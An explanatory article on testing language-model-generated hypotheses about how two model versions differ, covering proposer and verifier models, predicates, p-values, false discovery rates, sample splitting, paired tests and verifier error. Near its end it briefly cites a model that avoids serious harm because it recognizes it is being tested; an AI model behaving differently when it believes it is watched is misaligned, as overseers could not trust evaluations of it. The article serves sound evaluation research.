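# Testing whether language-generated hypotheses about model behavior are true

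## From a description to a claim that can be tested

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Developers revise these models often, and a revision made for one purpose can change a model's behavior in ways nobody looked for. Standard evaluations are of limited help in finding these changes because each measures something chosen in advance, such as skill at arithmetic or readiness to refuse a dangerous request. Unexpected changes show up only in the models' answers, and there are usually too many answers for a person to read. Since 2022, researchers have used a second language model to read samples of the text and describe in ordinary words how two models differ or what a group of outputs has in common. When the texts come from two models, researchers call this model diffing.

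Many of the resulting descriptions are false, including ones that read well. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran existing methods that include no statistical test, and often between 40 and 95 percent of the reports were false. A claim about a model describes a pattern that extends to answers the model has not yet given, so one strange answer is not enough to establish it. It is therefore safer to treat each description as a hypothesis, meaning a statement in ordinary language about how a model behaves, or how two models differ, that data could show to be false.

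### The proposer and the verifier

The procedure now in general use goes back to *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), by Zhong, Snell and colleagues. They gave GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, five texts from each of two collections and had it complete a sentence about how the second collection differed from the first. Because GPT-3 could take only a short prompt, each guess was based on a few texts, so they collected sixty guesses per problem from different samples. A second model scored each guess on 400 random pairs of texts by answering questions such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?", and the system kept the five guesses that best distinguished the two collections.

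The checking step greatly improved the results. Zhong and colleagues used 54 classification datasets for which people had already described how the two classes differed. A smaller version of GPT-3 alone produced a description close to the human one for 4 of the 54. Adding the checking step raised this to 17, and also training the model specifically to make the guesses raised it to 33. The largest version, with both the training and the checking, reached 41.

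The guessing model, called the proposer, reads sample outputs and writes hypotheses. The verifier is the language model or person that decides, text by text, whether a hypothesis holds. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, added most of what makes this checking a test. They gave the system one half of each collection, kept the other half for evaluation, and ran a significance test on every hypothesis they evaluated. Later work follows the same outline. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, look for side effects of retraining a model or editing facts inside it. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compare, among other things, two releases of the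 same Google model.

Suppose a company has an old and a new version of a chat model and wants to know what has changed. Both versions answer the same 1,000 prompts, which gives 2,000 answers. The company sets aside the answers to 500 prompts as test data and looks for differences in the rest, the discovery data. A proposer reads the discovery answers in batches, old beside new, until it has written 200 hypotheses. A person or program then rewrites each hypothesis so that it applies to a single text. The verifier takes the 1,000 test answers one at a time, with no sign of which version wrote them, and decides whether each of the 200 hypotheses holds. These 200,000 decisions give two rates per hypothesis, the share of each version's answers for which it holds. The company then runs a statistical test on each pair of rates and corrects the results for having run 200 tests. Kempf and colleagues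 worked at a similar scale, using 1,000 prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and evaluating their hypotheses on 500 held-out prompts.

### Rewriting a description as a predicate

Suppose one of the 200 hypotheses is "the new model is more likely to use slang". Zhong and colleagues got nearly the same sentence in 2023, when their system compared well-liked entries in Urban Dictionary, an online dictionary of slang, with the rest. The sentence makes sense as a description of a collection, but the verifier reads one text at a time, and a single text can't be "more likely" to contain slang. The verifier needs a predicate, a property that a single text either has or lacks, which in this case is "includes slang". A program then makes the comparison by counting how many of each model's texts have the property.

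The 2023 system did this rewriting automatically. A program searched each hypothesis for comparative adjectives and adverbs and had GPT-3 rewrite any phrase that contained one, so that "sounds happier than those from Group B" became "sounds happy". Some faults got through. For example, the proposer compared reviews of American Airlines and Delta and produced a hypothesis about American Airlines' staff being unfriendly. Because this property names one of the collections, it can, read literally, be true only of reviews of American Airlines, and it would separate the two collections even if the staff of both airlines were equally rude. "Refuses in the new model's curt style" would have the same fault.

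Other wordings look clear until someone applies them to a text. For example, "I woke up this morning" mentions only one person, so it is unclear whether it satisfies "mentions people". Zhong and colleagues suggest "mentions one or more humans" instead. "The new model is more cautious" is even less clear, since it could mean that the model refuses more often, hedges more, or adds warnings, each of which is a separate predicate. To judge "adds a warning nobody asked for", the verifier must also see the prompt, because only the prompt shows what the user asked for. Kempf and colleagues give the example of the answer "Yes, you should do it", whose meaning depends on whether the user proposed to help a friend or hurt one.

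If a program can count the property, no language model is needed. Kempf and colleagues checked a hypothesis about tables by searching for table markup, and found it in 0.7 percent of answers from the stable release of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and in 13.9 percent from a preview release. They also point out that a hypothesis can be too narrow to be useful, such as that a model uses the character "|" more often, or too broad, such as that a model "produces better responses".

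A predicate needs a direction to be a testable claim, here that the new model's answers have the property more often than the old model's. The proposer must choose that direction from the discovery data, because picking it after seeing the test data doubles the chance of a false alarm.

A testable claim must also state which prompts it applies to. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, a 2026 research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes an agent instructed to state both what the difference between two models is and precisely when it occurs. One finding in this form is that, when asked for an enthusiastic tone in something like a spoken script or a diary entry, Gemini 3 Pro frequently inserts emojis, while Gemini 2.5 Pro relies on capitals and exclamation marks. Without the condition, a test could easily miss the difference. If a behavior goes from never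 occurring to occurring half the time, but only on 20 of the 500 test prompts, the gap is 50 percentage points on those prompts and 2 points over the whole set. The condition is also the part of the claim most likely to be wrong. When the team planted behaviors that appeared only after a certain kind of prompt, its agent was generally much better at naming the behavior than the trigger.

The condition in a hypothesis should depend on the prompt, not the answer. "When it refuses, the new model is brief" compares the two models on different prompts, because they refuse different requests, so any difference in length may come from the requests. Choosing a fixed set of prompts first repairs the hypothesis, as in the fourth row below.

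| What the proposer wrote | Predicate for one answer | Prompts | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new model is more likely to use slang | includes slang | all | new above old |
| The new model is more cautious | adds a warning nobody asked for | all | new above old |
| The new model gives longer answers | is longer than 200 words, by a program's count | all | new above old |
| When it refuses, the new model is brief | refuses in two sentences or fewer | requests for help with a crime | new above old |
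| The new model is better | none; discard or ask for specifics | | |

### The validity score, the null hypothesis and the p-value

With a predicate in hand, the size of a difference is a subtraction. The validity score V is the share of model A's outputs that satisfy the predicate minus the share of model B's:

V(h) = share of A's outputs satisfying h − share of B's outputs satisfying h

V runs from −1 to 1. Zhong and colleagues defined it slightly more generally in 2023, giving each text a certainty between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. They used the average of three crowdworkers' ratings as the certainty. With a yes-or-no verifier, the two definitions are the same. In the running example, the new version is A. If the verifier finds unrequested warnings in 150 of the new version's 500 test answers and in 110 of the old version's, the shares are 0.30 and 0.22, and V is 0.08. Real scores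 are often about this size. "Mentions lack of legroom" scored 0.16 when Zhong and colleagues compared reviews of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary with reviews of Air Canada itself.

The 0.08 is an estimate. Language models choose their words partly at random, so another round of answers would have given a different number, as would other prompts. The test therefore starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the claimed effect is absent, and measures how badly the data fit it. When a claim has a direction, as this one does, the null hypothesis is that the true V is at most 0. Here that means the new version adds unrequested warnings no more often than the old one. If the null hypothesis is true, the proposer's hypothesis is false.

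Other null hypotheses are possible, and the choice affects what a rejection shows. *On p-Values and Statistical Significance* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) gives the usual textbook null for two groups, that the two proportions are equal, with no direction specified. Madras and colleagues use examples about a single model and a threshold, such as the null hypothesis that a model asked to summarize a famous novel exceeds 100 words at most a fifth of the time. The Google DeepMind interpretability team tells its agent to assume that the two models are identical. That is a far stronger assumption than V ≤ 0 for one predicate, so rejecting it shows less. It shows that the models differ somehow, but not whether they differ in the way the hypothesis describes.

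The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, computed on the assumption that the null hypothesis and everything else in the statistical model are correct. For 150 warnings against 110, the standard error of the difference is about 0.028, so the observed 0.08 lies 2.9 standard errors above zero, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.002. If the two versions really added warnings equally often, a gap this large in the new version's favor would turn up in about two of every thousand repetitions. (The calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent samples. A test that pairs the two answers to each prompt is as a rule sharper.)

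A p-value of 0.002 does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 0.2 percent chance of being true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list this misreading first in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. The calculation assumes the null hypothesis, so it cannot give the probability that the null is true. They also stress that a p-value tests the whole statistical model, including the assumption that nobody used intermediate results to decide which analyses to present. A proposer that writes its hypotheses after reading the data breaks that assumption unless the test uses other data. A large p-value does not show that the models behave alike. If the counts had been 115 and 110, the p-value would have been about 0.35, and the data would have been compatible both with no difference and with a rise of five or six points.

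### Error rates for a list of hypotheses

A p-value concerns one hypothesis, and the company has 200. Suppose 40 are true and 160 are false, and the company accepts every hypothesis with a p-value below 0.05. It might accept 32 of the true ones. It will also accept about 8 of the false ones, because each false hypothesis has a 5 percent chance of passing. About 8 of the 40 accepted hypotheses, or 20 percent, are then false.

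The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of that last percentage, the share of false hypotheses among those accepted. In the notation of Madras and colleagues, if R is the set of accepted hypotheses and N the set of hypotheses whose null is true, then

FDR = E[ |N ∩ R| / max(|R|, 1) ]

where E is the average over repetitions of the whole procedure and the "max" makes the fraction zero when the procedure accepts nothing. The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability of accepting at least one false hypothesis. In the example it is above 99.9 percent if the errors are independent, because 160 false hypotheses each have a one-in-twenty chance of slipping through.

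Whether to control the FWER or the FDR depends on how the results will be used. A company about to announce that a competitor's model gives dangerous medical advice should control the FWER, because even one false statement matters. Engineers following up a list of leads can tolerate a known fraction of false ones, so they can control the FDR instead. Zhong and colleagues did this in 2023, when they had crowdworkers judge 21 discoveries and kept 13 under a procedure that holds the FDR to 10 percent. On average, about one of the 13 would be false, though a particular list can be worse.

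If every hypothesis on the list is false, the FDR equals the FWER, because any acceptance is an error and the fraction of accepted hypotheses that are false is either 0 or 1. A procedure that actually holds the FDR to 10 percent will therefore report a difference between two identical models in at most one run out of ten.

### Compound hypotheses

Proposers tend to write long sentences that combine several claims. Pope and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version trained on another model's written reasoning. One hypothesis that passed their test attributes narrative asides, contradictory claims and occasional endorsement of problematic statements to the first model, and step-by-step analysis, explicit ethical limits and attention to transparency to the second. They explain that such bundles pass because their verifier scores how well a text fits one model or the other under the hypothesis,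 and each additional clause gives it another clue. Selecting hypotheses by this score therefore favors a bundle over any of its parts.

A bundle can pass because one of its parts is true. Take the hypothesis that the new version "uses headings, cites sources, apologizes, adds warnings and ends with a question to the user". Suppose the first four properties each appear in 10 percent of answers from either version, independently of one another, and only the closing question has become more common, rising from 20 percent of answers to 50. A verifier that accepts an answer when any part fits will accept about 67 percent of the new answers and 48 percent of the old. V is then about 0.20, the p-value is tiny, and the company wrongly concludes that all five properties have become more common. A stricter verifier that requires all five parts will accept almost no answers from either version, so V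 will be almost zero and the test will miss the one real change.

The wording of a verifier's instructions can make it easier for a whole hypothesis to get credit for one of its parts. Kempf and colleagues show their verifier two answers side by side and tell it to break the hypothesis into criteria and prefer the answer that clearly satisfies more of them. If the answers tie on four of five criteria, the fifth alone decides whether the hypothesis gets credit.

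The best measurements of the effect come from medicine, where language models grade answers against lists of criteria that physicians wrote. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) split criteria that bundle several requirements into equally weighted parts and had the same grader mark the same answers again. For 52 of the 219 "at least one of the following" criteria, the grader had originally given full credit to an answer that met exactly one branch. Splitting these criteria lowered scores in the affected conversations by 8.4 points with one grader and by 15.9 with another. Splitting "all of the following" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points. This is good evidence that the bundling was responsible, since a grader that had only become stricter would have lowered both sets of scores. The ranking of the six models did not change, which is some reassurance for people who run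 leaderboards but not for someone testing a description, who needs to know whether each part is true.

The remedy is to split. Zhong and colleagues did it crudely in 2022 by cutting off the proposer's sentence at the first comma or full stop, after GPT-3 had shown a habit of describing both collections in one breath. The guidelines for writing criteria in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) take apart a statement that George Washington was the first president and served two terms, and observe that most criteria containing "and" will come apart in the same way. Single predicates are easier to judge, though not easy. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, removed criteria that combined several independent conditions before testing 18 models as verifiers, and the best still reached only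 94.7 percent balanced accuracy on research reports and 89.4 percent on long records of coding work. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on true and on false cases.)

Splitting hypotheses increases the number of tests, since 200 hypotheses may become 500 predicates, each of which counts as a test. Some conjunctions should also stay whole. "Agrees to help and then leaves out the essential step" describes one behavior, and neither half is interesting alone. When a conjunction is split, any part that fails its own test should be dropped from the description, even if the original sentence did well.

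### Five ways for a finding to go wrong

Suppose the company has done all this, and the predicate about unrequested warnings has V = 0.08 and a p-value of 0.002. The finding may still be an accident of the sample, if the proposer noticed a quirk of the answers it read and the company tested the hypothesis on those same answers. It may come from verifier error, such as when the verifier counts every mention of a doctor as a warning and the new version mentions doctors more. It may result from testing many hypotheses, because among 200 false ones the chance that at least one reaches a p-value of 0.002 is about a third. It may be a duplicate. The 2023 system of Zhong and colleagues reported both the "rude and unprofessional attitude of the staff" and "the staff being rude and unhelpful", which a reader counting findings would count twice. Finally, the difference may be real but too small to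 matter, since Greenland and colleagues warn that very minor effects become statistically significant in large studies.

Fixing one of these faults generally does not fix the others. Fresh data does not correct a verifier that makes the same mistake on every batch, and a stricter significance threshold does not make a small difference important.

### A difference on these prompts, from an unknown cause

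A hypothesis that survives all five dangers has been shown to be true only of the prompts that produced the data. Pope and colleagues compared a Llama model with a copy that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. When the prompts presented a statement and asked whether the model would say it, none of 135 hypotheses passed. When the same two models had to finish a Wikipedia sentence from its opening words, about 10 of 50 passed, and these described the copy as leaving blanks and getting facts wrong. Kempf and colleagues tried their two methods on a model trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither method found the assumption, because it almost never appeared in answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts.

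Passing the test does not show why the models differ. Giving both versions the same prompts rules out different requests as the cause, but many other explanations remain. The new version's training may have made it more cautious, or only made its answers longer, leaving more room for warnings. Zhong and colleagues raise the same difficulty about their finding that women mention children or family more often than men do when describing happy moments. Women may mention other people of every kind more often, in which case the finding is little evidence of a focus on family in particular.

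Testing a proposed cause means changing it and seeing what happens. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, do this for causes in the prompt. Their system finds an odd behavior and proposes a reason for it, for example that misleading parameter names led a model to make a coding error. It then edits the prompt, here by renaming the parameters, draws 30 new responses and measures how often the error still occurs. Even after the 5 to 15 such experiments in each investigation, Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured outcomes as established, not the written explanation. The company could test its rival explanation in a similar way, by asking both versions for answers of exactly 150 words and counting the warnings again. If the cause lies in the training data, the test is to retrain the model without the suspected data, which costs much more.

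## Testing on data the proposer has not seen

Suppose the company's "new version" is mistakenly a second copy of the old one. Every hypothesis the proposer writes is then false. The two sets of answers will still differ by chance, and a proposer asked for differences will describe the ones it finds.

Suppose the company tests 200 such hypotheses, independent of one another, on the discovery answers. For each one it computes z, the observed difference divided by its standard error. For any one false hypothesis, z is zero on average, but the largest of 200 such values is about 2.7 on average, which gives a p-value of about 0.003. For a property that a quarter of the answers have, a z of 2.7 is a gap of 7.5 points, almost as large as the gap in unrequested warnings (30 percent against 22). If the company then tested the hypothesis with the largest z on answers to 500 new prompts, the expected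 difference would be zero.

Correcting for 200 tests does not fix the problem of testing hypotheses on the data that suggested them. A standard correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00025, but it assumes that the 200 hypotheses existed before anyone looked at the data. A proposer skips a huge number of possible patterns and writes down those that stand out. If it in effect chose the best of 10,000, z would average about 3.85 and the p-value would be about 0.00006, so a false hypothesis would usually pass even the corrected threshold. Nobody can work out the right correction, because the patterns the proposer skipped are not recorded.

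Some published systems do run a check on the discovery data. In 2023 Zhong and colleagues had their system keep only hypotheses with a p-value below 0.001 on the half of the data that supplied the proposer's samples. That is a sensible way to shorten a list, but the 0.001 is not an error rate, and they left the other half for human evaluators. Kempf and colleagues report how many hypotheses their verifier accepts on the data that produced them, and treat the figure only as a consistency check. (Analysts who sort texts into clusters and then test for differences between the clusters on the same texts make a related mistake.)

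### Splitting by prompt

Sample splitting means choosing hypotheses with one part of the data and testing them with the rest. *Methods of Selective Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (2025) traces the practice to a 1975 paper by the statistician David Cox. Its main advantage is that the test needs no assumption about how the hypotheses were chosen, as long as the choice depended only on the first part. This suits language models because nobody can write down the rule a model follows to propose a hypothesis. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) describes the split as simulating a fresh experiment.

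For the company, the procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the 1,000 prompts at random before any person or model reads the answers.
2. Keep all answers to a prompt on the same side, whichever version wrote them.
3. Use the discovery side freely to write, reword, screen and drop hypotheses.
4. Write down the final list, with each predicate, its direction, the prompts it covers, the verifier's instructions, the statistical test and the threshold.
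5. Run the verifier on the test answers with the version names hidden, and carry out the test once.

Keeping all of a prompt's answers on the same side of the split prevents a leak. Suppose the company has ten answers from the new version to a question about chest pain, and nearly all of them mention a doctor. If five land on each side, the proposer will notice the doctors in its five, and the other five will seem to confirm the pattern, although all ten answer the same question. Pope and colleagues split by prompt for this reason. Near-identical prompts can cause the same leak. Karvonen and colleagues found that WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations that Kempf and colleagues also used, contains large groups of automated requests that share a template. They grouped prompts that begin with the same 100 characters and kept at most five from each group. A company that wants to keep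 every prompt can instead put each group entirely on one side.

Writing down the list of hypotheses before testing also guards against a less visible leak. If "adds a warning nobody asked for" fails on the test answers and the company changes it to "adds a medical warning" and tries again, the test answers have become discovery data. Some methods allow test data to be reused, but they involve trade-offs and require planning in advance. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, suggest publicly archiving what the proposer wrote before anyone opens the held-out texts, so it doesn't matter that a language model might write something different on another run. They also have a person score the held-out texts before learning which group each text came from.

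The same split can also test whether the two versions differ at all. In the procedure of Modarressi and colleagues, a language model reads the discovery texts with their labels, here "old" or "new", and then guesses the label of each held-out text. The analyst counts the correct guesses, shuffles the true labels many times, and counts again after each shuffle. If k of B shuffles give at least as many correct guesses as the real labels, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1), so 4 out of 999 gives 0.005. With two answers per prompt, each shuffle should swap labels only within a prompt. The p-value is valid for any number of texts and any guessing model, provided the model never saw the held-out labels, even in training. A small p-value rules out the copying mistake but doesn't show what has changed.

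### The prompt as the unit of evidence

Because both versions answer the same prompts, the company can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose the 150 and 110 answers with unrequested warnings fall out like this:

| | Old version warns | Old version does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version warns | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| New version does not | 30 | 320 | 350 |
| Total | 110 | 390 | 500 |

The versions agree on 400 prompts, so those prompts don't show which version warns more often. On the other 100, only one version warns, and the split is 70 to 30. If the versions warned equally often, each of these 100 would be like a coin toss, and the probability of 70 or more heads would be about 0.00004. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples gave 0.002.

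Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula. Let d be the new version's score on a prompt minus the old version's, so that here d is 1 on 70 prompts, −1 on 30 and 0 on 400. Then

standard error of V = √(variance of d / number of prompts)

The paired calculation gives 0.020, compared with 0.028 for the unpaired one. The reduction is larger when the two models tend to warn on the same prompts. Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even between unrelated models, so pairing should usually help. With three or more versions, a mixed model (a regression that allows for differences between prompts) serves the same purpose. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that the paired test is a special case of it.

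If the company draws ten answers per prompt from each version, d becomes the difference between two rates, such as 7 in 10 minus 4 in 10, and the formula stays the same. The 5,000 answers per version are not 5,000 independent observations, because the ten answers to the question about chest pain mostly show how the model treats chest pain. Pairing removes any effect a question has equally on both versions, but not an effect it has on only one, so the company still needs to average by prompt.

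Treating answers to the same prompt as independent overstates the sample size by a factor known as the survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. Even a small ρ matters when n is large. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring the cultural values of language models, applies the formula to model evaluation. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, scored 8,830 responses that eight Gemini models gave to 350 prompts. The correlation was 0.171 and the design effect 5.15, so the responses carried about as much information as 1,716 independent ones. Error bars that ignored the correlation would be 2.3 times too narrow, and a test meant to pass 5 percent of false hypotheses would pass about 23 percent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a measurement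 in which the same mistake would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold.

Sampling more answers per question reduces the variance of the average score, but only up to a point. In an example of Miller's, a model's success rate varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Taking two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, taking four cuts it by half, and no number of answers cuts it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions instead cuts it by half. Adding new prompts is therefore better unless suitable prompts are scarce. Lowering the sampling temperature is not a good alternative, because it changes the behavior under study and, in another of Miller's examples, triples the smallest variance the analyst can reach.

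The usual formulas are also too optimistic when there are few independent units, such as prompts. *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50. If a hypothesis applies to only 20 of the 500 test prompts, an exact calculation like the coin-toss one is safer.

### Dividing a fixed number of prompts

Splitting the prompts leaves fewer for discovery, which makes it harder to find the right hypotheses, and fewer for testing, which makes it harder to confirm them. *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference* (2016) calls this the inference-prediction tradeoff.

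For the test side of the running example, the table gives the smallest true difference that the paired test would detect four times out of five. This assumes that d varies as much as it does for the warnings and that the company divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of hypotheses.

| Test prompts out of 1,000 | Testing 200 hypotheses | Testing 20 hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.0 points | 10.2 points |
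| 500 | 8.5 points | 7.2 points |
| 750 | 7.0 points | 5.9 points |

Screening the list from 200 hypotheses to 20 on the discovery data gains nearly as much as moving 250 prompts to the test side. It also cuts the verifier's work on the test answers from 200,000 decisions to 20,000. But screening can discard a true hypothesis. Zhao, Small and Rosenbaum (2017), in *Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses*, calculate how often the one true hypothesis among 100 shows the largest average when each has 100 observations. It does so 99 percent of the time if the true effect is half a standard deviation, 50 percent at a quarter (about 11 points in the running example), and 8 percent at a tenth. Keeping the best 20 is much less likely to discard a true hypothesis than keeping only the best one, but with only 250 discovery prompts a modest real difference could still drop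 out.

Splitting the prompts evenly between proposing and testing hypotheses, as Zhong and colleagues did in 2023, is a reasonable default. A company looking for a few large changes can use more of the prompts for testing, since large changes are easy to notice in a small sample. A company that expects many small changes needs more prompts in total.

Cross-fitting uses each half of the data for both proposing and testing. The company runs the proposer on half 1 and tests its hypotheses on half 2, then runs the proposer on half 2 and tests those hypotheses on half 1. Zhao and colleagues call their version cross-screening. Each round must keep the probability of accepting any false hypothesis to 2.5 percent instead of 5, so that the probability across both rounds is at most 5 percent. This limit holds even though the rounds aren't independent, since each uses both halves. With 200 hypotheses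 per round, the change raises the threshold for accepting one from about 3.5 standard errors to 3.7, but a real difference has two chances of being proposed.

Zhao and colleagues warn that the method does poorly when there are few hypotheses or a great deal of data. But they compare it with testing a fixed list on all the data at once, which a company can't do when its hypotheses come from that data. The drawbacks for the company are that it has to run the proposer a second time and that the second list partly repeats the first in other words.

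### Fresh prompts

Anyone with access to the two models can also collect new answers for testing. Answers generated after the company fixes the wording of a hypothesis cannot have influenced that wording, so they meet the same condition as held-out ones. The company could therefore give the proposer all 1,000 prompts, then collect answers to new prompts from the same source and use them exactly as it would use a held-out half.

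A test can also use prompts written to suit the claim. For example, to test the claim that a model inserts emojis when asked for an enthusiastic diary entry, one needs prompts that ask for such entries. Ordinary prompts contain few of these requests, but a writer can produce 200 in an afternoon. Kempf and colleagues suggest choosing prompts to suit the claim because only a small part of their WildChat prompts could have brought out the model's assumption that the user is a woman.

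If the new version adds warnings to 60 percent of 200 specially written questions about medication and the old version to 20 percent, the company has evidence that the versions differ on medication questions, but it has not learned how often its ordinary users will see a warning. Ten rewordings of one question also count as one question, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions when it calculates uncertainty. A writer who knows what the company hopes to find may unintentionally favor prompts that bring it out. It is better to tell the writer only the condition, such as "requests for an enthusiastic diary entry", without mentioning that the company is looking for emojis.

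### Editing prompts to test an explanation

Fresh prompts can also test claims about causes. Karvonen and colleagues published their prompt-editing system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), in August 2026 through a fellowship program at Anthropic.

In the main runs, CHIVE draws 30 responses from the model under study to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and looks for unexpected behavior. If a behavior is odd enough and appears in at least 30 percent of the responses, Opus writes a yes/no question that defines it, which stays fixed for the rest of the investigation. An agent then runs the editing experiments, usually 10 to 15 of them, including some meant to rule out rival explanations. A different model answers the fixed question for every response. In the case of the misleading parameter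 names, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 explanations. After the agent changed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it misstated the range in 1 of 30.

Karvonen and colleagues turn these results into claims that a given edit changes a given behavior. They count a claim as true if the behavior's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved by at most 15, and they discard the claims in between. The wide gap makes it less likely that chance produces a wrong label. If the true rate were 50 percent both before and after an edit, a swing of 50 points or more would occur about once in 7,000 comparisons with 30 responses on each side, and about once in 24 with ten on each side. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which reuses CHIVE to produce training data, draws ten responses on each side, so more of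 its labels are likely to be wrong.

For Gemma, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims. Filtering for claims with a concrete mechanism and balancing true and false ones left 1,637. An agent then redid each edit, and nearly 90 percent of the results reproduced. Removing claims whose edits changed more than one thing left 1,294. An investigation costs about two dollars in fees for the stronger model.

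One number in this design, the rate before the edit, comes from discovery data. It is measured on the same 30 responses in which Opus noticed the behavior, so it will tend to be too high and would fall somewhat on a second draw even without an edit. A threshold of 50 points allows for that drop, while a threshold of 10 would not. But an edit that completely removes a behavior with a 30 percent rate falls short of the 50-point threshold.

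A CHIVE result concerns one prompt, so the right unit is the single response, and 30 responses count as 30 observations. Finding out whether Gemma misreads other functions for the same reason requires testing it on other functions.

An edit also changes a prompt in ways the experimenter did not intend. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the model's answer changed in 14.9 percent of them. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning changed the answer in 14.1 percent, so the gender swap gave no evidence that the model responds to gender in particular. They propose comparing, prompt by prompt, the effect of the targeted edit with the effect of a harmless rewording of similar length. When they applied this method to an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical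 advice, only 5 of 120 tests reached significance. The method did detect a clear gender bias when a model guessed people's occupations from short biographies. CHIVE's failed edits provide a partial safeguard, because if several plausible edits leave a behavior unchanged and one removes it, general sensitivity to wording is an unlikely explanation.

Some causes of model behavior are hard to edit. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum post about CHIVE, gives the example of a model that refrains from serious harm because it recognizes that it is being tested. The natural experiment is to make the scenario more realistic and see whether the model then causes harm, but it is very hard to write a convincing scenario in which a model has the chance to kill someone.

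### Other kinds of prompts

A random split gives the test half the same kinds of prompts as the discovery half, in about the same proportions. If all 1,000 prompts are in English, a hypothesis can pass the test with a tiny p-value and still be false for every other language.

Pope and colleagues sorted prompts into groups by subject, wrote a hypothesis for each group, and tested it on held-out prompts from that group and on prompts from the other groups. They measured AUC, the probability that the verifier rates a random answer from one model as more typical of that model than a random answer from the other, so guessing would give 0.5. When they had planted a personality in one model, the average AUC fell from 0.94 within the group to 0.88 outside it. When they had edited ten facts in a model, it fell from 0.71 to 0.61 on one set of prompts, about halfway to guessing. Part of each drop may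 come from selection, because the averages include only hypotheses that had passed the test within their own group. But all the groups came from the same collection of prompts, and AUC could fall further on a new collection.

A company that wants its finding to apply across subjects can hold out whole subjects. It might look for hypotheses in questions about cooking, travel and software, and test them on questions about law and health. Zhao and colleagues make a similar point about cross-screening. They see no obvious technical value in agreement between two random halves of one data set, but think agreement between two deliberately different parts can matter to an investigator. For a claim about subjects in general, the sample size is the number of subjects, so two held-out subjects give two observations, however many prompts each contains.

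## How the verifier's errors create and hide differences

Held-out prompts and paired tests protect the company from sampling error, but not from a verifier that mistakes ordinary informal words for slang. How these mistakes affect the measured difference depends on whether the verifier makes them equally often on both versions' answers.

### Equal errors shrink a difference

For example, the hypothesis might be that the new version uses slang more often, and careful readers might find slang in 100 of its 500 test answers. A confusion table compares the verifier's decisions with the truth.

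| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains slang | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Contains no slang | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Total | 125 | 375 | 500 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases the verifier accepts, here 0.85. Specificity is the share of false cases it rejects, here 0.90. The verifier classifies 445 of the 500 answers correctly, but it labels 125 as containing slang when only 100 do, because its 40 false acceptances outnumber its 15 misses.

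If p is the true share of answers with slang, the verifier accepts a share

measured share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

which rearranges to

measured share = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

If the verifier has the same sensitivity and specificity on both versions, the term (1 − specificity) is the same for both and disappears when the company subtracts one share from the other:

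measured difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

Suppose 20 percent of the new version's answers and 12 percent of the old version's contain slang, but the verifier flags 25 and 19 percent, respectively. The measured difference is then 6 points, 0.75 times the true difference of 8.

The multiplier is called Youden's J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that guesses at random, which erases every difference. The best verifiers that Peng and colleagues tested would shrink a difference by about 11 percent on research reports and 21 percent on records of coding work.

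Shrinkage makes a real difference harder to detect. If we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the expected z falls from 3.5 with a perfect verifier to 2.3 with this one, and the company would need about 2.3 times as many prompts to bring it back to 3.5. But when the verifier's error rates are the same for both sets, a true gap of zero still gives a measured gap of zero on average, so the test keeps its stated rate of false alarms.

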